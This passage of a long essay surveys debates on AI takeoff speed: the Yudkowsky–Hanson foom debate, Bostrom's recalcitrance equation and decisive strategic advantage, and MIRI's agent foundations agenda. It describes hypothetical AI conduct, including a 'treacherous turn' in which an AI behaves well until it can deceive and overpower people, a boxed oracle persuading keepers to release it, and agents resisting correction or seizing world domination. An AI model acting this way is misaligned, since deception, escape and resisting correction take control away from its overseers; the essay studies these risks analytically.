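A simple model supports this less than it seems to. In the model, an AI's ability y grows at the rate dy/dt = m × y^a. The number m sets how fast the loop runs at the start, and a sets the returns, which diminish if a is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. The table shows how long an AI starting from y = 1 takes to become a thousand times more able, first with m at 7 per cent a year and then with m 10,000 times larger.

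| Returns | Slow loop | Fast loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diminishing (a = 0.9) | 142 years | 5.2 days |
| Constant (a = 1) | 99 years | 3.6 days |
| Increasing (a = 1.1) | 71 years | 2.6 days |

The important quantity is the speed of the loop. All three kinds of return give a soft takeoff on the slow loop and a hard one on the fast loop. More extreme returns make more difference (the slow loop takes about 875 years if a is 0.5 and 14 years if a is 2), but there is still no narrow range of returns between stagnation and explosion.

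Yudkowsky's better argument was about that speed. A two-gigahertz processor takes about 10^15 steps in a week and nearly 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason why a machine's development should fall within this range, which seems wide only to humans. The argument works if the AI's own thinking limits its progress. At first, the limit would be the speed of the human programmers improving it, and later improvements might have to wait for experiments or new chip factories. Yudkowsky answered that a capable AI would find ways around the slow steps, by stealing computing power or inventing nanotechnology.

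In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. The debate then moved from the speed of takeoff to how much warning people would have. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

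### Three accelerations in the human past

Hanson looked to the history of economic growth for guidance. He found only three times in the last few million years when growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since industry began. He thought a fourth acceleration might come within the next century and raise the growth rate by another two or three orders of magnitude. At the lower figure, the economy would double every 55 days and grow about a hundredfold in a year. At the higher figure, it would double in less than a week.

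Hanson concluded from the earlier cases that the gains had spread more evenly each time. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but many peoples took up farming, and many countries industrialised after Britain. He attributed this to knowledge leaking between competitors. Chimpanzees could not copy what humans knew, but farmers and manufacturers could copy one another, and he expected AI developers to do the same.

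Yudkowsky objected that farming, one of the events on the list, set too low a standard. He thought the right precedents for a self-improving AI were the origin of life and the origin of human minds, both of which left the winner with no serious competitor. He later complained that everybody in these arguments had a favourite comparison and stuck to it. *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson's 2013 reply, claimed only "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior". The prior is weak because a trend toward equal gains that rests on three events could easily be a coincidence. But Yudkowsky's list was even shorter, and the evidence about its events was poorer because they happened so long ago.

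Hanson's other historical case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, a human version of recursive self-improvement, and he foresaw what those tools would be years before most people. His team nevertheless lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools require thousands of small insights accumulated among many builders and users, which a team working alone cannot supply. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because his tools did not speed up his own engineering enough to sustain further rounds of improvement. The distinction is fair, but it makes the question depend on the strength of the loop, which neither man could measure for AI.

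### A fast takeoff with no single winner

Hanson thought he understood a future with whole-brain emulations, or "ems", better than any other. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan, that thinks and works as the person would. *Emulations Go Foom* describes how an em industry might develop, starting with the first investors. When a project with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try it, and most fail within a decade. Once one of them produces a sane and cooperative em, investment rises sharply, and Hanson could not see how the leader would then be much more than a year ahead. The leader still has to make its ems cheaper, win over regulators and persuade customers to reorganise their work. By the time ems cost less than human wages, several firms may be selling them.

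After that the whole economy accelerates. Ems run faster than people, owners can copy them at will, and some ems work on better ems and chips. The leading firm might earn trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson expected other firms and countries to share in the growth. He said in 2011 that growth could happen very quickly on a world scale and that the issue was "how local will it be?" Of the four takeoff questions, he and Yudkowsky disagreed somewhat about speed and fundamentally about concentration.

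Shulman thought ems would concentrate power even if nobody had a secret theory of intelligence. A government could scan a few loyal experts, test the copies exhaustively, and run millions of them with identical aims. If any copy's aims began to drift, the government could restore it from a saved version. The copies could do billions of person-years of research while rival states were still deciding what to do. Hanson replied that firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a firm in private hands.

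Hanson never fully answered this objection. He had good evidence that commercial secrets leak, but a state that seized the leading project would not be trying to sell anything, and it could forbid its staff to leave. Shulman's scenario also doesn't require a single machine to leap ahead by recursively improving itself. One project could pull ahead for political reasons, so a person could reject most of Yudkowsky's argument about intelligence and still worry about a single winner.

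### Architecture, content and the live debate

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson decided that the main disagreement was over the relative importance of "architecture", the basic design of a mind, and "content", the many separate pieces of knowledge that such a design can hold. If a few deep insights about architecture matter most, one team might find them and far outpace everyone else. If minds improve mainly by accumulating content, a firm that shares and buys content will beat a genius who starts from scratch.

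In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson roughly calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times. He guessed that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or between sixty and seventy doublings, to go from insignificance to taking over the world, and he had seen no sign in AI research of so many powerful ideas waiting in a row. Yudkowsky corrected the schedule. He thought people might spend years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, which would help it with the rest. On this schedule, the growth in any one week is less extreme, but more of the process happens when outsiders might notice.

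Yudkowsky had a separate reason to doubt that AIs would advance together. Two AIs that each learned about apples would store what they learned in different forms, so they could not easily trade it. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually appear in many styles and then converge. He argued that academic AI researchers had little reason to make their programs compatible, but companies with customers would have more. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to hand-code common-sense knowledge for computers to reason with, because its builders were at least collecting content.

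Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a certain design that does a certain job. Hanson said it was more like the quality of New York City, which consists of thousands of little things and has no single location.

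Yudkowsky supported his side with the finding from IQ research that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Hanson replied that this could come from brain chemistry or from clever people marrying each other, and that nobody had found a piece of architecture that clever people have and others lack. Yudkowsky also raised Shulman's argument that whoever had ems that ran 10 per cent faster would soon control the whole market. He then weakened it by conceding that real markets are inefficient, citing a study in which factories differed fivefold in productivity and the worst took ten years to close.

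The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided. Hanson remarked that the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

### The returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a research problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked how much more thinking the AI can do after each round, relative to the amount it put in.

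Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, a number physicists call k. The reaction grew, but it doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew the theory well enough to predict which movement of a control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had comparable knowledge of AI, and he warned readers not to take the reactor as an argument that an intelligence explosion would happen.

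Yudkowsky described three cases. If k is below 1, each gain requires exponentially more investment than the last, so a million machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one such machine would. If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over the economy's mental work and growth speeds up everywhere. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the first AI to cross the threshold has a hard takeoff. In his example, it designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver in 72 hours, and uses the proteins to start building nanotechnology.

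Yudkowsky's evidence ranged from the growth of the human brain to chess programs and Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips. He relied most on an argument from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so natural selection had apparently not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to the human mind. He inferred that an AI able to improve its own brain should grow faster than a civilisation whose members could not improve theirs.

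Yudkowsky did not estimate k. As a next step, he proposed that each side state its return curves precisely enough for historical data to refute some of them. The evolutionary evidence is also indirect, because it concerns how hard it was for blind selection to improve brains over millions of years, and an engineer might find the same steps much easier or much harder. Even a good estimate would not have settled his main disagreement with Hanson, because a whole economy of AIs could have a k well above 1 while no single AI pulled ahead of the rest.

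### What each man wanted people to work on

In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson separated two worries that people discussed as "friendly AI". One was how the winners of a race to build AI would treat the losers. The other was whether the machines would cooperate with their makers or rebel. He asked which mattered more, and Yudkowsky chose the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

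Hanson suggested handling the race between projects with remedies that an economist would use in other industries. Projects could merge, share information or buy shares in one another, so that each gained something if a rival won. He illustrated this with the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who lend to the countries fighting a European war. A player whose country is under threat may find it cheaper to buy control of the attacker than to fight.

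Hanson's proposals for the machines themselves also relied on incentives. He thought developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations might do, as the owner of a dangerous dog should. Insurers would then require tests and slower development where necessary. If project leaders were overconfident, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might produce an estimate of the danger that the leaders would believe. Once ems or AIs were numerous, he expected property law to protect humans, because the machines would need the same law to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought that powerful AIs would have little trouble agreeing to exclude the slow, defenceless humans from that protection. Hanson answered that it would be far from easy to exclude humans and keep the institutions intact.

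Yudkowsky wanted a theory of goals that survive self-modification. He wrote that an AI would have to rewrite itself a billion times in a row without changing its ultimate goals. If each rewrite carried a one-in-a-billion risk of spoiling those goals, the chance of preserving them through all billion rewrites would be only about 37 per cent. He therefore wanted a guarantee, which would require new mathematics. He granted that some of the work was public relations, such as warning careless researchers, but called the core of it "a win-or-fail math problem" without any social aspect.

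Hanson himself linked this agenda to the hard takeoff. He read Yudkowsky as saying that an AI would become all-powerful within weeks, would never be both weak and visible, and would reveal little while weak about its values when strong. On this view, the only option was to design a provably reliable AI and a good set of values beforehand, then persuade developers to use them. Hanson added that if most of the world believed this, governments would regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons, and much of the urgency would disappear. He also warned that people who took the plan seriously would see it as an act of war, however kind the intended values were.

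Yudkowsky distrusted tests because an AI would face different circumstances once it became powerful, which would also be true after a slow takeoff. Hanson asked why people could not test AIs repeatedly as they passed through the near-human range, slowing development where necessary. The answer, unlike Yudkowsky's objection, depends on how long AIs take to pass through that range.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's different recommendations may be evidence that their forecasts shaped the research they favoured, but each man's training may have suggested both the forecast and the research. Hanson had published on the economics of machine intelligence a decade earlier, and Yudkowsky had been designing Friendly AI since 2001. Yudkowsky noticed this difference in background himself, describing Hanson's models as full of "little black boxes" much like humans, and his own profession as looking inside the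 box.

Hanson's views on timing also led him to argue against putting a lot of effort into AI risk yet. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that people would know more later and that the resources had other uses in the meantime. That advice makes sense only if there will be clear warning before the dangerous period. But at the end of the 2011 debate, Hanson had said that somebody should be working on the problem and that he was glad it was Yudkowsky.

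### Scoring the debate

In 2021, around the time of his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled faster and earlier than he had argued. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced broad abilities without any AI rewriting its own code. He was admitting that he had been wrong about how AI would advance, but not that he had been too alarmed. These results also make recursive self-improvement look less essential to rapid progress than his 2008 posts had implied.

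The debate included smaller predictions that outsiders could later check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the book, put Hanson slightly ahead, though its verdict ranged from a tie to a clear win for him depending on how one weighs the topics. Hanson had said in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the rise of deep learning well. Yudkowsky had expected the critical breakthrough to be a prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor. The review also sided with Hanson on sharing between AI systems, since developers routinely reuse one network's learned representations in another. Some readers disagreed because laboratories still trained most large models from scratch and could easily merge two only if both had started from the same point.

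Cyc is harder to count in Hanson's favor. He was right that an AI needs a vast amount of content, but language models got theirs by training on human writing, and almost none of it came from people entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method could acquire knowledge without a project like Cyc, but he had not expected it to need so much text and computing power.

Hanson restated his position in 2023, in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a new transition within the next few centuries. The transition will last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had told readers to watch for a transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century. After fifteen years of progress in AI, Yudkowsky had come to believe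 that developments were arriving sooner than he had argued, while Hanson now allowed more time for them.

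## The Future of Humanity Institute and Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) turned the dispute over takeoff into an argument with defined terms, an equation and a chain of consequences. The book reached many readers who had never heard of SL4 or Overcoming Bias. Bostrom had been writing about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence since the 1990s, and his estimates of how long it would take had varied.

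### From "soon" to "days rather than years"

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) is mostly about when computers would match the human brain. A short section near the end gives Bostrom's reasons for expecting superintelligence soon afterwards. AIs would help build better AIs, and success would attract funding. Engineers could copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training. Even if nobody improved the software, the same AI would think faster on each new generation of chips.

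Only the argument about chips included a number, and that number points to a soft takeoff. If processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, an AI would take fifteen years to become a thousand times faster.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years". He argued briefly that this step looked much easier than reaching human-level AI in the first place. He thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with it, so the choice of its top goal was extremely important. He recommended friendliness, citing Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He did not explain why a second superintelligence would not soon catch up with the first, though a transition of a few days, unlike one of several decades,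 would explain it.

Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, presented an intelligence explosion lasting weeks or hours as one type of scenario. It also allowed for a "more gradual and multi-polar" transition, with power divided among several parties.

### Three speeds

The 2014 book gave takeoff a starting point and an end point. It starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", far beyond the combined intelligence of all humanity. Bostrom distinguished three durations:

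- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
- a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days (a later chapter adds weeks).

A takeoff of three years is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms, though Vinge would have called it soft.

Bostrom linked each takeoff speed to how people could respond. A slow takeoff would give them time to test different approaches, train experts and negotiate treaties, and the better solutions they developed would make most earlier preparations obsolete. In a moderate takeoff, people could use the institutions and security systems they already had, but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, the outcome would depend entirely on preparations made beforehand.

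Bostrom admitted that history seemed to favour a slow takeoff. Nothing had ever transformed the world in hours or months, and even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He nevertheless judged a slow takeoff improbable, for reasons he organized around an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Intelligence rises quickly if the effort is large, the resistance is small, or both.

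Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and finding it could take an AI from below human ability to far above it. People might also overlook progress in systems that still seemed stupid. Following Yudkowsky, he argued that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to humans but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences.

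An AI might also improve by acquiring knowledge. Bostrom imagined one that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. More hardware could help too. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times more computing power. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called such spare capacity a "computing overhang". Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that delay would add to it. (Luke Muehlhauser was then MIRI's executive director.)

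Bostrom also expected optimization power to rise. Investors and researchers would rush to improve a machine that had reached human level. Later the machine might pass what he called the crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself, and each gain would add to the effort behind the next. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. He did not say that a fast takeoff was more likely than a moderate one.

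*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, found the case weak. One objection in the discussion was that developers would use up the easy gains before an AI reached human level. They would be unlikely to build a machine that could read extremely fast and then keep it from reading the internet until it was as intelligent as a person. Developers of language models did train them on much of the public web while the models were still far below human level, so the Library of Congress example is less convincing now.

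The notes also questioned how soon an AI would reach the crossover. If Google made web searches 10 per cent faster and its employees spent half a per cent of their working time on searches, they would save only 0.05 per cent of their time, which would hardly speed up the next improvement. An AI would have to take over a large part of its developers' work before the feedback mattered much.

### Working through the equation

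The equation gives very different futures depending on what happens to recalcitrance. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Let I start at 1, let the rate constant be 1 per year, and let t be the time in years.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, a more capable AI is working on an easier problem. The equation is then dI/dt = I², and intelligence becomes infinite after one year, though physical limits would stop a real machine first. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, the problem gets harder faster than the AI gets better. The equation is then dI/dt = 1/I, and growth slows but never stops.

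| Recalcitrance | Intelligence at time t | After six months | After ten years | Time to reach 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | Already infinite | About 9 hours short of a year |
| Constant | e^t | 1.6 | 22,026 | 6.9 years |
| Rises as I | 1 + t | 1.5 | 11 | 999 years |
| Rises as I² | √(1 + 2t) | 1.4 | 4.6 | About 500,000 years |

As in the model of Yudkowsky's "keyhole", the speed of the loop also matters. If the loop runs at 1 a day instead of 1 a year, the AI with constant recalcitrance reaches 1,000 within a week, while the one in the bottom row still needs nearly 1,400 years.

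Bostrom worked out an example with both human and machine effort. People apply a constant amount of effort, and the AI doubles in ability every eighteen months, roughly in line with past improvements in chips and software. Since constant effort produces larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling. After the crossover, the point at which the AI's own effort equals that of the people, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. By Bostrom's definition, this is a moderate takeoff.

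The example assumes that human effort was constant, but Bostrom had given a reason to doubt this in 1998. He noted then that a new chip took about 400 engineers and that the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development, figures that had grown over time. If effort had doubled whenever chip performance did, the same record of progress would imply constant recalcitrance, and growth would be exponential rather than approaching infinity in finite time.

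The equation's main weakness is that nobody can measure recalcitrance separately. As Bostrom noted, one calculates it from the effort applied and the resulting improvement, so some value of recalcitrance will fit any growth curve after the fact. Forecasting a takeoff requires knowing recalcitrance at levels of intelligence that no machine has reached. The equation also has no unit of intelligence, and it does not specify whether a machine twice as intelligent does twice as much useful research. Such a machine might still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. Researchers later tried to estimate the returns to AI research from data.

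Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, investigated recalcitrance by examining one ability, prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or gathering better data. Its calculations can be no more accurate than perfect and no faster than the hardware allows. Reasoning alone cannot improve the assumptions a system holds before it sees any data, and better data has to come from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI could not improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own code.

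This is a good reason to expect an AI to need chips and data from outside. But a ceiling prevents a takeoff only if human-level AI is already close to it, which Benthall did not show. Bostrom also discussed the possibility of rising recalcitrance, though Benthall wrote that he never mentions it. Bostrom noted that people often make the easiest improvements first, and he expected the recalcitrance of brain emulations to fall sharply once the first one worked and then perhaps to rise again.

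### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

Bostrom's argument then moved from speed to power. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". A project with such a lead could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency might be an AI, a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or even a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

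Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The loser finished 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months after the winner. A one-month lead is enough for the first project to finish a week-long takeoff before the second begins, but if takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects will be taking off together even if the first has a five-year lead.

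In a moderate takeoff, the leading project might or might not be able to stop its rivals. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months up to the crossover and three months after it. A project with a six-month lead becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and can then disable the rival. If the lead is only one month, the rival is two months past the crossover when the leader becomes strongly superintelligent, and it is much less clear that the leader could stop it.

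Hanson had argued that leaks would keep competitors close together. Bostrom agreed that imitation helps the followers, but thought an AI could keep secrets better than a company because its parts, unlike employees, would not resign or take bribes. This advantage applies only after the AI has replaced most of the people on the project. Until then, the staff can leak as much as those on any other project.

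Bostrom did not think a project with a decisive advantage would necessarily use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dominate the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union, but the government did neither. Bostrom attributed such restraint to the costs of conquest, uncertainty about the result, and people's reluctance to risk everything they have. Conspirators must also worry that a smaller group among them will seize power next. A unified AI would not have that problem, and it might not share the human aversion to risk.

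If an AI gains a decisive advantage, its goals determine what happens to everyone else. Bostrom called the task of making a superintelligence serve its makers' aims the control problem. He argued that they had to solve it on the first attempt, before the machine became superintelligent, because nobody could correct the machine once it had that advantage.

### Which later chapters need a fast takeoff

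Most of the book comes after the chapter on speed, and some of that material would still apply if takeoff were slow and no project gained a decisive advantage. The takeover scenario in chapter 6 would need revising because it assumes a superintelligence without peers. So would the argument in chapter 8 that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, since Bostrom based it partly on the first mover's advantage.

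The other two premises of that argument, which Bostrom had set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), do not depend on speed. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Together, the two theses suggest that a superintelligence might have a motive to harm people. To show that it would also have the power, Bostrom had to argue either that it would gain a decisive advantage or that catastrophe could happen another way, such as through many AIs gaining power together.

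Chapter 8 also introduces the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its plans, and turns against people once they can no longer stop it. In Bostrom's main illustration, driverless vehicles and military robots gradually get smarter and make fewer mistakes over "years and decades", and the public learns to regard smarter machines as safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI, find nothing wrong and release it. This argument against relying on tests assumes that the AI can plan ahead and expects to become strong, but not that it becomes strong quickly. A slow takeoff would give researchers more chances to catch an AI deceiving them, but it would also give the AI more time to earn their trust.

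Bostrom's chapter on the control problem divides the possible methods into limiting what an AI can do and shaping its goals. One method, which he calls social integration, depends on the speed of takeoff. It relies on laws, trade and the power of other agents to keep an AI in check, just as they restrain a charitable foundation with a bad mission. Bostrom rejects it for fast and moderate takeoffs in which the winner takes everything, because nobody could punish an agent with a decisive advantage. It would be more useful in a slow takeoff, though an AI with bad goals would still do some harm with its share of power. The later chapters on giving an AI good values would also matter in a world of many AIs, but a mistake in one machine's values would usually do much less harm there than in a world controlled by a single AI.

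Bostrom gave one chapter to outcomes in which several superintelligent agents share power, drawing heavily on Hanson's economics of brain emulation. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s as tractors and cars replaced them. Machines could push wages below what people need to survive, while people who owned capital might become extremely rich. Much would then depend on who owned capital and how governments taxed it. These problems could arise even if no machine deceived or overpowered its makers, so solving the control problem would not solve them.

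Bostrom also gave a reason to prepare for less likely scenarios. If governments noticed an intelligence explosion coming, they would probably take over the leading projects, leaving a few activists with little influence. Activists could achieve more if governments remained unaware, or if early work affected how governments got involved. He therefore suggested that activists might do most of their planning for these cases even if they thought them less probable. Someone who took this advice might prepare for a takeoff without warning while expecting plenty of warning, which makes it harder to infer researchers' forecasts from the problems they chose.

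### Emulations, oracles and races

Bostrom and his colleagues at FHI also wrote about narrower problems. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, is a roadmap that divides emulation into scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scans into a model and running the model. Researchers can work on these steps without any view about takeoff.

But the order in which these capabilities arrive could affect the speed of takeoff. If computing power comes last, the first emulations are likely to be slow and expensive, and to improve as chips do. If scanning comes last, there may already be enough computers to run many fast copies. Emulation would probably also give more warning than other kinds of AI. Bostrom thought that a working emulation of an insect's brain would let researchers make a decent guess at how much work remained, and that AI research might have no such milestone.

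In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They considered physical isolation, rewards, restrictions on information, and control over the AI's motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be dangerous. It might, for example, persuade its keepers to release it. This danger, like the escape of Vinge's prisoner, does not depend on the speed of takeoff.

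Takeoff speed has more effect on whether an oracle would be useful. Muehlhauser and Bostrom warned that if one team built and confined a powerful AI, other teams would probably be close behind and might be less careful. The first team would then have little time to get answers that could protect people from the others. A team far ahead of its rivals could ask its questions more slowly and check the answers.

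Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much each team would mind a rival's safe victory.

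When all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by 0.2, a leader that is too careful will lose, because the second team will prefer to cut its own precautions and win. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With total enmity, or 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. With enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. Less obviously, the model also shows that teams that know more about one another's capabilities can face a greater risk than teams that know nothing.

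The model requires a single race in which the first team to finish wins everything and a disaster harms everyone, but it does not specify how long takeoff lasts. A fast takeoff is one reason to expect such a race, but a government could also produce one during a slow takeoff by seizing the leading project and shutting down the others. If companies released a series of gradually better systems, they would race many times, and after a small disaster they could behave differently in the next round. Researchers at Oxford later studied how to govern that kind of competition.

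## MIRI's mathematics of self-modifying agents

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI's goals would survive a billion rewrites. Two years later, a short paper from the Singularity Institute made this aim part of a research programme. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that the first AI with humanlike skill at AI research might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. In the process, it might have to make a million consecutive changes to its own code without making a catastrophic one.

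An AI can notice that a tactic has failed and try another, but if it damages its own goals, it may no longer want to repair them. The paper compared a well-designed AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. Such an AI should also reject changes that would spoil its goals, provided it can correctly predict their effects. Much of MIRI's later mathematics is about making that prediction correctly.

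If an AI makes a million changes to itself and each carries its own independent risk, that risk can be no more than about one in 100 million per change for the AI to have a 99 per cent chance of getting through all of them. To be 95 per cent confident of so low a rate from testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million trials without a failure. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for his interest in proof in a 2013 post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the millionth proved change is as safe as the first.

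The 2010 paper also recommended research on brain emulation, forecasting and international cooperation. MIRI turned to technical work at the start of 2013 for several reasons, all of which would apply at any speed of takeoff. Muehlhauser listed them that year in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He thought nobody else would do the work. He also said that it attracted more capable people than strategy research did, that academics took it more seriously, and that FHI and other groups had taken over some of MIRI's earlier activities.

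### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its full programme on 23 December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI later retitled the document *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the usual name for this kind of research.

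Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant, and a superintelligence could find much stranger solutions.

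MIRI was looking for a description of an intelligent agent acting in the real world that resembled the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by searching a tree of every possible continuation. No computer can finish that search, but programmers who understand it know what a practical chess program is supposed to approximate.

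The agenda covered six topics. For each one, the table lists a related assumption about advanced AI and an assessment of how much of the problem would remain in a slow takeoff.

| Topic | A typical question | Assumption behind it | In a slow takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic world models | How can an agent find "diamond" in a model of physics that its programmers never imagined? | The AI's concepts will outgrow those of its makers | Remains, but people can check each new version |
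| Decision theory | What would happen if a program did something that it will not in fact do? | The AI will make decisions beyond human oversight | Remains, but people can correct more bad decisions |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has had time to prove? | Even a superintelligence has limited computing time | Unchanged |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor it cannot predict? | The AI approves its own redesigns | Less urgent while people approve them |
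| Error tolerance | How can programmers keep an agent from resisting correction? | The first design will contain mistakes | Remains, but people can practise on weak systems |
| Value learning | How can an AI learn what people want from examples? | Nobody can write human values down in full | Remains, but people can add examples as gaps appear |

Soares and Fallenstein discussed the intelligence explosion mainly to explain their choice of topics, and did not say how long takeoff would last. They expected machines to do much of the research on the way to superintelligence, so they thought people should concentrate on work they could not safely delegate. An AI would have its own reasons to improve its vision or command of language, but people could hardly rely on an AI with an incentive to deceive them to design safeguards against deception.

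The choice of problems in this passage follows from the assumption that machines will do AI research. Without that assumption, there would be no reason to rank safety problems by whether machines could solve them. If machines did the research slowly, the ranking would still make sense, but people could delegate a small task, study the results for a year and then delegate a slightly larger one. So the choice of topics depended on recursive self-improvement, and the speed of takeoff affected how much people had to finish beforehand.

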